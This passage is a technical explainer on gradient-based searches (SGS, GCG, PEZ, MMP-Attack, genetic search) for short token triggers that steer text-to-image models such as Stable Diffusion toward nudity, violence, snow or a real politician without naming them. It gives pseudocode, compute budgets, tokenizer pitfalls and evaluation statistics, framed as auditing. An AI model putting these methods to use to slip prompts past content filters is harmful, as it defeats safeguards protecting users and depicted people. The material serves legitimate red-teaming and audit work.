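The true order is the reverse of the predicted one. A program that relies only on the gradient chooses A, which makes the trigger slightly worse. If it first computes the true loss of the two candidates with the best predictions, it chooses C, which improves the trigger. It would find B, the best candidate, only by checking all three.

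### Why candidates need a second check

The tangent is reliable only near the point where it touches the curve, and swapping one token for another can mean moving far from that point. There is some evidence from language models that this matters in practice. In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) searched for glitch tokens, which a language model cannot handle properly and often fails to repeat. At each step they considered only the 32 tokens closest to the current one. When they widened this neighbourhood, the search generally found fewer glitch tokens, which they attribute to the Taylor estimate becoming less accurate with distance. That is plausible, but glitch tokens also tend to cluster, so a search that stays close to the last one would have an advantage even with perfect estimates.

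Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. They searched for prompts that make the language model GPT-2 produce a given three-token text. Their method averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, while an older method, AutoPrompt, uses only the gradient at the current token. Averaging raised the success rate from 29% to 58%, counting only texts for which at least one run of some method had succeeded. Both methods checked the true score of their top-ranked candidates, so the gain came from better ranking. As with candidate B in the example, the check can't help when the gradient ranks a good token too low for it to be checked.

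Checking candidates by their true loss is still common, and it seems to help considerably. Wallace and colleagues computed the true loss of about 20 candidates per position and reported that this "greatly improves results". *AutoPrompt* (2020) does the same with the k best candidates, which takes k extra forward passes. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes a version for CLIP that searches for a prompt matching a given picture. At each of 3,000 steps, it ranks the swaps by gradient, picks randomly from the top of the ranking, computes the true loss of each pick and keeps the best.

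As Zhai and colleagues describe SGS, the token with the best predicted value replaces the old one immediately, without this check. SGS still found triggers, so the check is evidently not essential. But some updates probably made the trigger worse, so an auditor who wants the strongest possible trigger has good reason to add the check.

The program can also reject any swap that does not lower the loss, as in the AutoPrompt implementation described in *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021). In the example, this would have prevented the switch to A. But the program then cannot pass through a slightly worse trigger to reach a better one, which a search that accepts every proposed swap sometimes does by accident.

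### The whole loop

The following pseudocode uses the settings of Zhai and colleagues. The lines marked with a plus sign are the optional check.

```
allowed = vocabulary − start and end markers − excluded words
encode the 1,000 explicit prompts once and store the vectors
trigger = k random allowed tokens              (k = 2, 3 or 4)
best_total = infinity

repeat for 20 epochs:
    cut the 1,000 captions into 32 batches of up to 32
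    for each batch:
        put the trigger in front of each caption and encode it
        loss = sum of 1 − cos(triggered vector, explicit vector)
        compute the gradient g at each position of the trigger
        for each position, with current embedding t:
            rank the allowed tokens t′ by (t′ − t) · g, lowest first
            replace the current token with the top-ranked one
          +     or: compute the true loss for the top 20 and use
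          +     the best, provided it lowers the current loss
    total = loss of the current trigger over all 1,000 captions
    if total < best_total:
        best_total = total
        best_trigger = trigger

return best_trigger
```

An epoch is one pass through all the captions. With 32 batches per epoch, the trigger goes through about 640 rounds of updates. For a four-token trigger, ranking about 126 million possible swaps takes only 20,000 captions' worth of forward and backward passes. Checking 20 candidates at each of the four positions adds 1.6 million encodings. This check is practical, since it takes just under half an hour on a graphics card that encodes 1,000 captions per second.

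Zhai and colleagues leave a few details unclear. They describe the method in general as using triggers of three to five tokens, but their experiments use two, three and four. They keep the trigger with the lowest accumulated loss, but do not explain how they accumulate that loss. Adding up the batch losses during an epoch would mix the scores of many triggers, because the trigger changes after every batch. The pseudocode avoids this by testing the trigger on all 1,000 captions at the end of each epoch.

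They also don't specify whether they recompute the gradient after each swap. The pseudocode computes it once per batch and uses it for all positions, but each prediction is calculated with the other tokens held fixed. If several tokens change together, their effects may overlap or cancel out. Ebrahimi and colleagues recomputed the gradient after every change when they wanted strong attacks, and applied several changes at once only when they needed many examples quickly. Recomputing it in SGS would take up to four times as many passes for a four-token trigger, which is still a small amount of computation.

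The published search is greedy, so it keeps only the best option at each step. Zhai and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step, and projected gradients, but neither improved the results significantly.

### How the search fails

A search that changes one token at a time can get stuck in a local optimum, a trigger that no single swap can improve even though a better one exists. For example, if the trigger "a b" has a loss of 1.0, "c b" has 1.2, "a d" has 1.3 and "c d" has 0.4, either swap that leads from "a b" towards "c d" raises the loss, so a program that accepts only improvements will not make it. The sign of a local optimum is that the loss stops falling in one run while runs from other random starts reach clearly lower values. Running 20 epochs, as Zhai and colleagues do, gives less protection than restarting with new random tokens, because each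 epoch continues from where the search already is.

It is unclear how often this happens. Wallace and colleagues tried several starts and found that the final losses were similar, which suggests that their tasks had many triggers of about the same strength. But Jones and colleagues found that AutoPrompt, which resembles SGS with the added check, succeeded in only 29% of runs even though some run had shown that a solution existed. Their task was stricter, since the model had to produce an exact text, and a trigger that only moves pictures toward snow should be easier to find. Still, one failed run is weak evidence that a concept has no trigger, so an auditor should try at least five or so random starts before recording that the search found nothing.

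Without the check, a run may also fail to settle. The gradient at token A can indicate that switching to token B would lower the loss, while the gradient at B indicates the same for switching back to A. The search then cycles through the same few tokens, and the loss goes up and down. The cause is error in the Taylor estimate, so checking the true loss is a better remedy than adding epochs.

The search can also overfit, finding a trigger that suits the search captions in particular. The loss is then low on those captions and much higher on captions the search has not used. With 1,000 captions the risk is limited, because four tokens carry only about 62 bits, too few to reflect the details of so many sentences. The trigger can still reflect features that many of the captions share, such as the placeholders for names in CC12M. It can also fit the last batch of 32 better than the rest, which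 is another reason to compute the total loss over all the captions.

An auditor can reduce overfitting by choosing the final trigger on data not used in the search. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) used a similar search to find tokens that accompany CLIP's class labels, then selected the final sequences by their performance on a validation set of 10,000 images. For SGS, the auditor could search with 800 of the 1,000 captions and use the other 200 to choose among the results. The auditor should not use the MS-COCO captions for this choice, because they would then no longer be held-out prompts.

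Overfitting to the text encoder is harder to notice, because all the captions pass through the same one. Wallace and colleagues saw similar overfitting in triggers for a question-answering model. Deleting tokens always made a trigger less effective on the model used in the search, but could make it more effective on a different model. For one trigger, deleting tokens raised the success rate on the other model from 49.7% to 72.9%.

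The remaining failure comes from the tokenizer. The search handles tokens as entries in a list, but a user types text, which the tokenizer may split into a different sequence from the one the search found. Some tokens in CLIP's vocabulary carry an end-of-word mark. Converting tokens back to text turns each mark into a space and joins a token without a mark to whatever follows. Encoding then converts the text to lower case before splitting it. Both steps appear in the version of the tokenizer published by MindFormers, another machine-learning library.

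Suppose the search returns the fragment "sno", which has no end-of-word mark, followed by the letter "w", which has one. Written out, they form "snow", which the tokenizer turns back into the single token for "snow", so the excluded word returns and a word filter would catch it. If a trigger is at the front of the prompt and its last token has no end-of-word mark, that token merges with the first word of the caption. For example, a trigger ending in "gl" turns "a man rides a bike" into "gla man rides a bike". Some tokens can't be typed because they represent only part of a character, such as a piece of an emoji.

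All of these cases can be tested by converting the complete prompt to text, splitting it again and comparing the tokens. Wu and colleagues apply a similar test to each token before their search begins and remove those that fail. This removes tokens that can't be typed, but it misses pairs such as "sno" and "w", which can each pass the test on their own. Wallace and colleagues split the trigger again after each replacement during the search, and found that the problem rarely affected the search for triggers of three to six tokens. An audit should still compute the final loss from the typed text, because users can only enter the trigger as text.

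## Other search methods and how to choose

SGS keeps one trigger at a time and picks new tokens from a gradient estimate. Other methods keep several triggers at once, test more candidates, search the continuous space between tokens or work without gradients. These alternatives matter to an auditor because a search that finds nothing may have been too weak to find a trigger that exists.

Zhai and colleagues found that neither beam search nor projected gradient descent significantly improved on greedy search. A beam search with five triggers tries swaps at one position in all of them, keeps the five best results and moves to the next position. A trigger that looks second-best at first can still lead to the best result, but each round takes about five times as much computation. Projected gradient descent moves a token's embedding a step in the direction that lowers the loss, then replaces the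 result with the nearest token.

The greedy search also converged faster than either, although Zhai and colleagues give no figures for this. Beam search needs accurate scores to decide which triggers to keep, so it may have had little effect if its scores were only gradient estimates.

### Greedy coordinate search

Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG) spends most of its computation on checking candidate token swaps. It became known through attacks on language models, but it works on any text encoder whose weights are available. Like the CLIP search described earlier, it draws swaps at random from the top of the gradient ranking and keeps the one with the lowest true loss. It typically checks 512 swaps per step, drawn from the 256 highest-ranked tokens for each position.

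The random draw allows lower-ranked tokens, such as candidate B in the earlier example, to be tested. Testing the swaps takes a lot of computation, because with batches of 32 captions, 512 swaps require 16,384 encodings per step.

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) used GCG in *TROPT*, a software framework for this kind of search, to find prompts that reproduce a given picture in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For one picture, a five-token search returned "tiny cup floating cat dragon", with a CLIP similarity of 0.508 to the picture. With 20 tokens, the similarity rose to 0.627, but the prompt became mostly gibberish. They show only two pictures, but GCG evidently works on an image generator's text encoder.

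GCG can still get stuck. *ADAPT* used it to search for texts that strongly activate particular features inside a language model, and found that the result depended heavily on the starting text. Text written by a language model was a better starting point than random tokens in 62% of configurations. That advantage is too small to justify using only one kind of starting text.

### PEZ: a continuous prompt with real tokens

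*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ to solve a problem with projected gradients. Suppose an embedding has only one number, with token A at 0 and token B at 1. The search starts at A, where the gradient is −1, and the step size is 0.1. The first step moves the search to 0.1, but the nearest token is still A, so the projection returns it to 0. This repeats at every step, so the search never reaches B.

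PEZ keeps the continuous value between steps. It computes the gradient at the nearest real token, A, but applies the step to the stored value, which moves to 0.1, 0.2 and so on. After six steps the value is 0.6 and the nearest token is B, so PEZ computes the gradient at B from then on. Many small steps in the same direction can add up to a token swap, and steps in opposite directions cancel out.

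Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find an eight-token prompt for each picture, with 3,000 steps per prompt. They then generated new pictures from the prompts and compared them with the originals using a larger CLIP model that was not used in the search. On pictures from LAION, a web collection, the average similarity was 0.697. CLIP Interrogator, a tool that combines automatic captions with a large bank of stock phrases, scored 0.707 with about 77 tokens but only 0.539 when limited to eight.

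They also tried leaving out the projection, so that the prompt was eight free vectors. The similarity fell to 0.408, even though CLIP and the image generator shared a text encoder. A vector between tokens can apparently score well with CLIP without leading the generator to produce a matching picture. Longer prompts caused a milder version of this problem. The search score kept improving as prompts got longer, but the pictures were best at about 16 tokens.

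*Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises PEZ and similar methods because the vectors they optimise often correspond to no valid token. This is only partly fair to PEZ, which computes every gradient at real tokens and returns real tokens. But the vector PEZ updates can drift far from the token where it computed the gradient, which makes the gradient a poor guide for updating that vector.

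Several newer methods aim for more readable prompts. *PromptEvolver* (2026) describes two of them: PH2P, which delays the projection, and EDITOR, which starts from an automatic caption. Readability is a drawback in a search for triggers, which should look meaningless. Producing readable prompts can also be slow. *Visually Guided Decoding* (2025) reports that, on one A100 graphics card, PEZ took 193 seconds per prompt and PH2P took 34,265 seconds, or about nine and a half hours. The paper's own method, in which a language model writes the prompt, took 15 seconds.

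### MMP-Attack: aiming at a picture as well as a text

SGS compares texts only with texts. MMP-Attack, the method of Yang and colleagues, also uses a picture of the target. Its purpose is to make the generator replace one object with another, for example a car with a bird, by adding four tokens to the end of the prompt. The search maximises

cos(v, v_image) + λ cos(v, v_text)

Here v is CLIP's vector for the prompt with the four tokens, v_image is its vector for a reference picture of a bird, v_text is its vector for "a photo of bird", and λ sets the weight of the text target.

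Choosing the nearest token is a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so an ordinary gradient cannot pass through it. Yang and colleagues use straight-through estimation, which includes this step when computing the loss but ignores it when computing the gradient. The program evaluates real tokens and applies the resulting gradient to stored continuous vectors, which is essentially the same update as in PEZ. A search runs for 10,000 steps, returns the tokens with the lowest loss, and takes about six minutes on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

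The experiment used five objects: car, person, bird, dog and knife. These give 20 pairs of an original and a different target, with 100 images generated for each pair. An image counted as a success only if the target appeared and the original disappeared. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the original disappeared in 92.0% of the images, the target appeared in 87.2%, and both happened in 81.8%. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, both happened in 86.4%. Random suffixes succeeded in only 0.6% of cases.

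Yang and colleagues also adapted MMA-Diffusion, an earlier attack that uses GCG, to the same task. Each search took about 12 minutes, twice as long as with MMP-Attack, and they report that MMP-Attack has a notable advantage over existing methods. The adapted attack had only the text target, so this comparison doesn't show that straight-through estimation is better than GCG. Some, perhaps most, of the gap may come from MMP-Attack's reference picture.

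The experiments with λ support this explanation. With λ = 0, the search used only the picture. Success rose as λ increased to 0.1, then fell rapidly towards λ = 1. Yang and colleagues conclude that the picture matters more than the text. The low value of the best λ exaggerates this difference, however, because CLIP similarities are usually much higher between two texts than between a text and a picture. If v had a similarity of 0.7 to the target text and 0.25 to the picture, the text would contribute 0.07 of the total of 0.32 at λ = 0.1, but 0.7 of 0.95 at λ = 1.

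The starting point also made a difference:

| Start | Original object disappears | Target appears |
|---|---|---|
| End marker | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Random tokens | 84.1% | 82.0% |
| Synonym of the target | 92.0% | 87.2% |

The end marker was not among the allowed tokens, so the first projection jumped to a distant word and made the gradient less accurate. Starting from a synonym worked best, but it may favour suffixes that readers can understand. An auditor looking for meaningless triggers should therefore try random starts too.

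One of the subtler suffixes, "rwby migration reed mone", changed the generated images from cars to birds, while each of its four words alone still gave cars. Yang and colleagues regard all four words as unrelated to birds, but "migration" seems related. The example still shows why a search has to test tokens in combination.

Each search used a single original object, but the suffixes often worked on others. Yang and colleagues tried each suffix for version 1.4 on the three objects that were neither its original nor its target. Every suffix worked to some extent. One of the weaker ones succeeded about 40% of the time, while the best, which they had found for turning dogs into people, succeeded 99% of the time on cars, birds and knives.

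Suffixes found on Stable Diffusion 1.4 succeeded in 50.4% of images on version 2.1, and suffixes found on version 2.1 succeeded in 66.8% on version 1.4. The original object disappeared about equally often, in 72.3% and 71.3% of images respectively. But on version 2.1, about 22% of images lost the original object without gaining the target, compared with under 5% on version 1.4. Suffixes apparently disrupt a new model more easily than they steer it. Yang and colleagues also show two successes on DALL-E 3 but give no success rate.

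Universal semantic triggers have to keep the original object, so none of these figures measures them. A trigger that put snow around every cyclist, for example, would fail a test that requires the cyclist to disappear. The loss also doesn't reward keeping the object, because neither "a photo of bird" nor the picture of a bird contains anything from the original prompt.

An auditor could adapt the method by using each caption's explicit prompt as the text target and a picture generated from that prompt as the image target. Both targets would then contain the cyclist and the snow. Generating pictures for 1,000 captions would take about 83 minutes at five seconds each, and the search would again need only CLIP. Whether this would find better triggers than SGS is an open question, but the gain from the reference picture makes it worth trying.

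### Searching without gradients

Someone who has access to a text encoder's output vectors but not its weights can still compute the loss of any candidate, but not the gradient used to choose which candidates to try. One option is a genetic algorithm, which makes small random changes to a group of candidates, keeps the best and repeats. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, compared a genetic algorithm with two other methods for finding five characters that, when added to a prompt, move its CLIP vector as far as possible from the original.

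They measured success by how badly the pictures matched the original prompt. The average CLIP similarity was 0.277 without an attack and 0.271 with random characters. Greedy search lowered it to 0.255, projected gradients to 0.226 and the genetic algorithm to 0.203. When the aim was to erase a particular object, the genetic algorithm and projected gradients did about equally well, at 0.186 and 0.189.

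Steering images towards a chosen concept is harder. Yang and colleagues gave the genetic algorithm a target text and allowed it 32 characters and 10,000 evaluations per search, but it replaced the object in only 14.2% of images on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Random changes rarely succeed because far fewer of them turn a car into a bird, for example, than ruin the prompt.

*CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, 2025) combines a genetic algorithm with Monte Carlo tree search. The genetic algorithm first changes three characters in the prompt, so "bicycle" may become "bic)cle". The tree search then adds three characters at the end. Each branch is one possible next character. To judge a branch, the program fills the remaining places at random several times and computes each result's similarity to the original prompt. Ordinary tree search averages these trials, but CAHS-Attack also stores the best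 one, so that the average doesn't hide a rare strong combination.

On short prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, CAHS-Attack lowered the similarity between the original and the changed prompt to 0.185, compared with 0.522 for the best earlier method. On long prompts it reached 0.328, compared with 0.781. Most of the effect comes from damaging words in the prompt, and the tree search contributes little. The genetic algorithm alone reached 0.234 on short prompts, and adding a fixed "###" to its result gave 0.212.

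CAHS-Attack therefore differs from a trigger search in that it changes the original words, works on one prompt at a time and has no target concept. To look for triggers with it, an auditor would have to leave the captions intact, reward similarity to the explicit prompts and average over many captions. Xia and colleagues did not test such a version, and the weak result of the genetic algorithm with a target text is a reason for caution. They call CAHS-Attack a black-box attack, but it has to query the CLIP text encoder thousands of times.

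Gradient-free search can find a specific target when the task is easier. Ben-Tov and Sharif used random search on an OpenAI embedding model that returns only vectors. They optimised ten passages to appear in search results for questions about Harry Potter. At least one passage reached the top ten for more than 70% of questions not used in the optimisation. The passages had room for many more tokens than a trigger does, and they only had to rank highly in the search results.

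### Comparisons under equal conditions

Most papers compare a new method with baselines that have different targets or budgets. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* is more useful because it tested PEZ, GCG and random search on the same task, with 3,000 steps each. Each method had to recover a prompt from every image in a set containing ten images generated from each of 100 prompts. The paper then compared images generated from the recovered prompts with images from the original prompts, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images are more alike.

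PEZ produced closer pictures than GCG or random search and needed much less time, because it runs the encoder forwards and backwards once per step and doesn't test a batch of swaps. GCG did only about as well as random search, and both hardly improved after the first 25 steps. Two methods based on trained models had a better (lower) FID than PEZ, which scored 280. PRISM, in which a vision-language model repeatedly revises the prompt, scored 262, and the automatic captioner BLIP-2 scored 270. The original prompts scored 210.

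The methods ranked differently on CLIP similarity, the score that the searches were designed to maximise. GCG was among the best, slightly ahead of PEZ, and BLIP-2 scored lower than all the search methods. A better search score therefore did not mean better pictures. SGS uses a different score, the similarity between two texts, but the same problem could occur. It is safer to keep several triggers with low losses, generate pictures with each, and choose among them by comparing the results.

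In 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 methods, giving each the same amount of computation. One of the tasks closely resembles a trigger search. Each method added 30 tokens to a passage to bring the passage's vector close to the average vector of search queries on a topic, measured by cosine similarity. They ran each method on four text encoders, eight topics and three random starts, and ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached.

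Three versions of greedy coordinate search led the ranking. PAL had an average rank of 2.31, MAC 2.48 and ordinary GCG 3.14. Differences below about two ranks were not statistically significant, so the three are effectively tied. PAL tests 128 candidates per step instead of 512, so it can run more steps with the same computation. MAC adds momentum, carrying part of the earlier gradients into each new step. The ranking by loss agreed closely with the ranking by success on held-out queries.

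The order was also similar in their benchmark on language models, where HotFlip without a check of the true loss came last and testing random swaps worked about as well as GCG. The published version of SGS chooses tokens in much the same way as that version of HotFlip. This is the best available evidence that SGS should check its candidates against the true loss, although nobody has yet run this comparison on universal semantic triggers.

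In the 2026 language-model benchmark, PEZ trailed the greedy coordinate methods, including GCG. GCG also reached a better loss than PEZ in the 2024 study, and PEZ did better only when that study compared how well the methods recovered pictures, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. An auditor can run both methods and choose between their results by comparing the pictures.

### Choosing by access and budget

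The following estimates use typical settings and batches of 32 captions. They assume a computer that encodes 1,000 texts per second, takes three times as long per text when it also computes a gradient, and takes five seconds to generate a picture. Each row is for one random start.

| Method | Access needed | Computation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGS, 20 epochs | Encoder weights | 20,000 texts with gradients | 1 minute |
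| SGS, checking 20 candidates per position | Encoder weights | 1.6 million texts | Half an hour |
| PEZ, 3,000 steps | Encoder weights | 96,000 texts with gradients | 5 minutes |
| GCG, 500 steps with 128 candidates | Encoder weights | 2 million texts | 35 minutes |
| GCG, 500 steps with 512 candidates | Encoder weights | 8.2 million texts | 2.3 hours |
| Random or genetic search, 10,000 candidates | Encoder output | 320,000 texts | 5 minutes |
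| Search by generated pictures, 10,000 candidates | Finished pictures only | 320,000 pictures | 18 days |

Actual run times can differ a lot. Ben-Tov and Sharif measured about 60 minutes for their own implementation of GCG and 149 minutes for a popular alternative, using the same model and number of steps.

An auditor who has the encoder's weights and up to an hour per concept can first run plain SGS and PEZ from five random starts each, which takes about half an hour in total. If neither finds a trigger, the next step is SGS with the check or GCG with 128 candidates. Five GCG runs of 100 steps take as long as one run of 500 and are probably better, because most of the improvement comes in the early steps and different starts can lead to different optima. If more computing time is available, adding a picture target is more promising than raising the number of candidates to 512.

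If only the encoder's output is available, the simplest choice is random search over tokens, using the true loss of every candidate to choose which swaps to keep. It probably needs far more than 10,000 candidates to find a specific concept, but testing a million would take only about nine hours.

When a service returns only finished images, a full search over many captions is rarely practical. The auditor should first find triggers on a public text encoder and test them on the service. If that fails, searching with one or two captions can reduce the time to a day or so, but the triggers found may work only for those captions.

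## Measuring how far the images have moved

A search produces a few tokens with a low loss, but the loss only compares texts. To measure a trigger's effect on the images, an auditor has to generate some and score them. Studies of attacks usually report a success rate, which is the share of images or attempts that meet some criterion. A success rate suits triggers poorly because a concept can appear strongly, faintly or in only one corner of an image.

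Suppose a snow trigger puts a dusting of snow on the roofs behind every cyclist. For the same pictures, a strict judge would record a success rate of 0% and a lenient judge 100%. Zhai and colleagues make a similar point about asking people whether a picture contains violent features, since people have different thresholds for what counts as violent.

Success rates can also hide differences between triggers. In *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023) searched for suffixes that swap one object for another. They generated five pictures per suffix and counted the suffix as successful if at least three matched the target. By that rule, a suffix that works on two of the five pictures scores the same as one that does nothing.

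The criterion matters even more if it only requires the output to change. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) altered photographs to make vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, mention a chosen target. The answer changed in 66.4% of 6,615 comparisons but contained anything related to the target in only 0.756%. Adding tokens to a text-to-image prompt also changes the picture almost every time, so the score has to measure movement toward the target concept.

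### The Semantic Shift Rate

Zhai and colleagues measure this movement with the Semantic Shift Rate (SemSR). They write one fixed sentence for each target concept, such as "A picture of winter with snow" or "An oil painting style picture". CLIP then scores how well a picture I matches the sentence:

s(I) = cos(image vector of I, text vector of the fixed sentence)

The shift caused by a trigger is the score of the triggered picture minus the score of the original picture. A shift of 0.06 means little by itself, because it could be most of what is achievable for snow and a small part of what is achievable for a famous face. SemSR therefore divides it by the shift that the explicit prompt causes:

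SemSR = [s(triggered) − s(original)] / [s(explicit) − s(original)]

Suppose the original picture of a cyclist scores 0.18 against the snow sentence, the triggered picture scores 0.24, and the picture from the explicit prompt scores 0.26. The trigger raised the score by 0.06 and the explicit prompt raised it by 0.08, so SemSR is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75. A value of 0 means that the trigger has no effect on the score, 1 means that it raises the score as much as naming the concept does, and a negative value means that the picture has moved away from the concept.

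The formula describes a single picture, and Zhai and colleagues do not explain how they combine the results for 1,000 captions. The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a second caption is about a skier, so the original picture already contains snow and the explicit prompt adds only 0.01. If the trigger adds 0.03, that caption has a SemSR of 3. The average of the two ratios is (0.75 + 3) / 2 = 1.88, whereas the ratio of the summed shifts is (0.06 + 0.03) / (0.08 + 0.01) = 1.0. Averaging the similarities first and dividing once is much safer.

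An average SemSR of 0.75 could also mean either that 75 of 100 pictures look just like their explicit versions and 25 have not changed, or that all 100 have moved three quarters of the way. Estimating how often a filter would fail requires distinguishing these cases, so it makes sense to report a success rate and the threshold used alongside SemSR.

### When the denominator is small

Images from the same prompt differ from seed to seed, so every average similarity contains some sampling noise. SemSR divides by the gap between the original and explicit scores, which magnifies the noise when the gap is small. In the cyclist example the gap is 0.08, so an error of 0.005 in either direction in the triggered score changes SemSR from 0.75 to 0.81 or 0.69.

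If the explicit prompt barely works, the three scores might be 0.18, 0.195 and 0.20. SemSR is again 0.75, but the gap is only 0.02. The same error of 0.005 now moves SemSR to 1.00 or 0.50, so the trigger could appear as strong as the explicit prompt or only half as strong.

For larger samples there is a useful approximation. Let R be the SemSR, D the gap between the explicit and original averages, and σ the standard error of each average. If the three averages have independent errors, then

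standard error of SemSR ≈ (σ / D) × √(1 + R² + (1 − R)²)

The following table assumes that the similarity of single pictures has a standard deviation of 0.03, which makes σ equal to 0.03 divided by the square root of the number of captions. It shows the approximate 95% margin around a SemSR of 0.75:

| Captions, one picture each | Gap of 0.08 | Gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.21 | ±0.84 |
| 100 | ±0.09 | ±0.37 |
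| 1,000 | ±0.03 | ±0.12 |

Using the same captions and seeds for all three sets usually reduces the error, because part of the variation cancels out. An auditor can estimate the actual margin with a paired bootstrap. To do this, the auditor draws captions at random with replacement, recomputes SemSR from all three pictures of each drawn caption, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) uses this kind of bootstrap to compare image generators.

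Gaps can be small with CLIP. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 automatic measures on 2,400 generated pictures with their prompts, including some pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. CLIP's scores clustered in a narrow range, which made good and bad pictures hard to tell apart. The auditor should therefore check the gap before computing any ratio. If the explicit prompts move the score by no more than the noise, SemSR is meaningless for that concept, and either the explicit prompts or the fixed sentence needs rewriting.

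### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Zhai and colleagues put triggers of two, three and four tokens in front of their MS-COCO test captions. For the random-token baseline, they used random sequences of the same lengths.

| Target concept | Random tokens, all lengths | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Blood and violence | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
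| White people | −0.08 to −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Black people | −0.04 to −0.03 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Donald Trump | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Oil painting | 0.06 to 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.02 |
| Snow | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

All 21 triggers score higher than the random tokens, which stay between −0.08 and 0.09. With four tokens, the difference is too large for noise to plausibly explain. The weakest four-token trigger reaches 0.63, and the oil painting trigger has about the same effect as writing "oil painting". This is good evidence that the search finds sequences with a specific effect.

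Random tokens in the baseline also make pictures slightly more like oil paintings at every length, so part of the 0.44 for the two-token trigger probably comes from adding odd tokens of any kind. Zhai and colleagues don't report how many random sequences they tried. The number matters because, in Fraser's experiment with invented words, a few meaningless strings had a very consistent effect while most had little. An auditor should use many random sequences and compare the trigger with their whole range as well as their average.

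Longer triggers are stronger on average. The mean score over the seven concepts is 0.37 for two tokens, 0.63 for three and 0.80 for four. But the four-token triggers for nudity and for Black people score slightly below the three-token ones, and the three-token trigger for blood and violence scores slightly below the two-token one. In principle a longer trigger should do at least about as well, since one could add a nearly neutral token to the best shorter one. The drops are only 0.01 to 0.04 and probably reflect either a search that missed a better sequence or sampling noise, which could produce drops this small even with 1,000 captions.

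Zhai and colleagues conclude that styles are relatively easy targets and that a specific person is the hardest. Oil painting has the highest value at four tokens, but the triggers for Black people are far stronger at two and three tokens. The public figure has the lowest value at three and four tokens, although at four tokens it is only 0.04 below blood and violence. These rankings are tentative because they cover seven concepts, with apparently one trigger per concept at each length.

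Their tables have no error bars and give only the ratios, not the three average similarities, so readers can't work out how small the denominators were. The search also adds uncertainty that more pictures would not remove, because a new search starting from other random tokens would find a different trigger, perhaps a considerably stronger or weaker one.

### What people saw in the pictures

Zhai and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair came from the original caption. The other came from the explicit prompt or from the original caption with three random tokens, a three-token trigger or a four-token trigger. Evaluators gave one point to the picture that showed the target concept more strongly, or half a point to each if the two seemed equal or neither showed the concept.

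The study used 100 pictures per trigger, so a score of 50 means no difference from the originals. This design avoids the problem of different thresholds because evaluators never have to decide how much snow is enough.

The scores can be converted to roughly the same scale as SemSR by subtracting 50 and dividing by the result for the explicit prompt. For the four-token snow trigger this gives (90 − 50) / (94 − 50) = 0.91, and for the public figure (69 − 50) / (86 − 50) = 19/36 = 0.53. Zhai and colleagues report only the raw scores. In the last two columns, the rescaled value comes first and SemSR follows in brackets:

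| Target concept | Random | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | Explicit | Rescaled, 3 tokens | Rescaled, 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 51 | 82 | 90 | 91.5 | 0.77 (0.74) | 0.96 (0.73) |
| Blood and violence | 50 | 63.5 | 68.5 | 75.5 | 0.53 (0.42) | 0.73 (0.67) |
| White people | 51 | 61 | 67 | 67 | 0.65 (0.74) | 1.00 (0.82) |
| Black people | 50 | 86 | 90 | 93 | 0.84 (0.98) | 0.93 (0.94) |
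| Donald Trump | 50 | 54.5 | 69 | 86 | 0.13 (0.33) | 0.53 (0.63) |
| Oil painting | 50 | 76.5 | 97 | 97 | 0.56 (0.56) | 1.00 (1.02) |
| Snow | 50 | 80 | 90 | 94 | 0.68 (0.63) | 0.91 (0.81) |

Human judgments and CLIP scores broadly agree. The 14 pairs of values correlate at 0.87, or 0.80 without the three-token trigger for the public figure, which is the weakest by both measures. The random tokens score 50 or 51 throughout. People saw no difference even for oil painting, where three random tokens have a SemSR of 0.08, so a SemSR below about 0.1 probably has no practical meaning.

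The two scales measure slightly different things, because a pairwise choice records which picture shows more snow but not how much more. If every triggered picture moves halfway toward its explicit version, SemSR is 0.5, but people may still choose the triggered picture every time, which gives a rescaled value near 1. A rescaled value above SemSR therefore suggests that many pictures show a partial but visible shift. This may have happened with snow and, more clearly, with nudity.

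For the public figure, the difference is reversed. The three-token trigger achieves a third of the full shift as measured by CLIP, but the evaluators' score for it was only 4.5 points above no difference. This may be because the pictures contain things CLIP associates with the politician, such as a dark suit or a flag, but no recognisable face. An auditor looking for triggers that depict a real person should trust people, or a face recognition system, more than CLIP.

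Some of the disagreement is noise. If the 100 comparisons are independent, the standard error is up to 0.14 for the rescaled value of 0.53 and up to 0.08 for the value of 0.91. For both four-token triggers, the difference from SemSR is about 0.10, which is therefore not significant. The value for white people is the least reliable, with a standard error that could be as high as 0.39. The explicit prompt scored only 67, probably because many original pictures already showed white people, so the denominator is only 17 points.

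Zhai and colleagues also left two-token triggers out of the study and did not ask participants whether the images still showed the people and objects in the original caption. They do not report how many people took part or how often the participants agreed with each other.

### Problems with the measure itself

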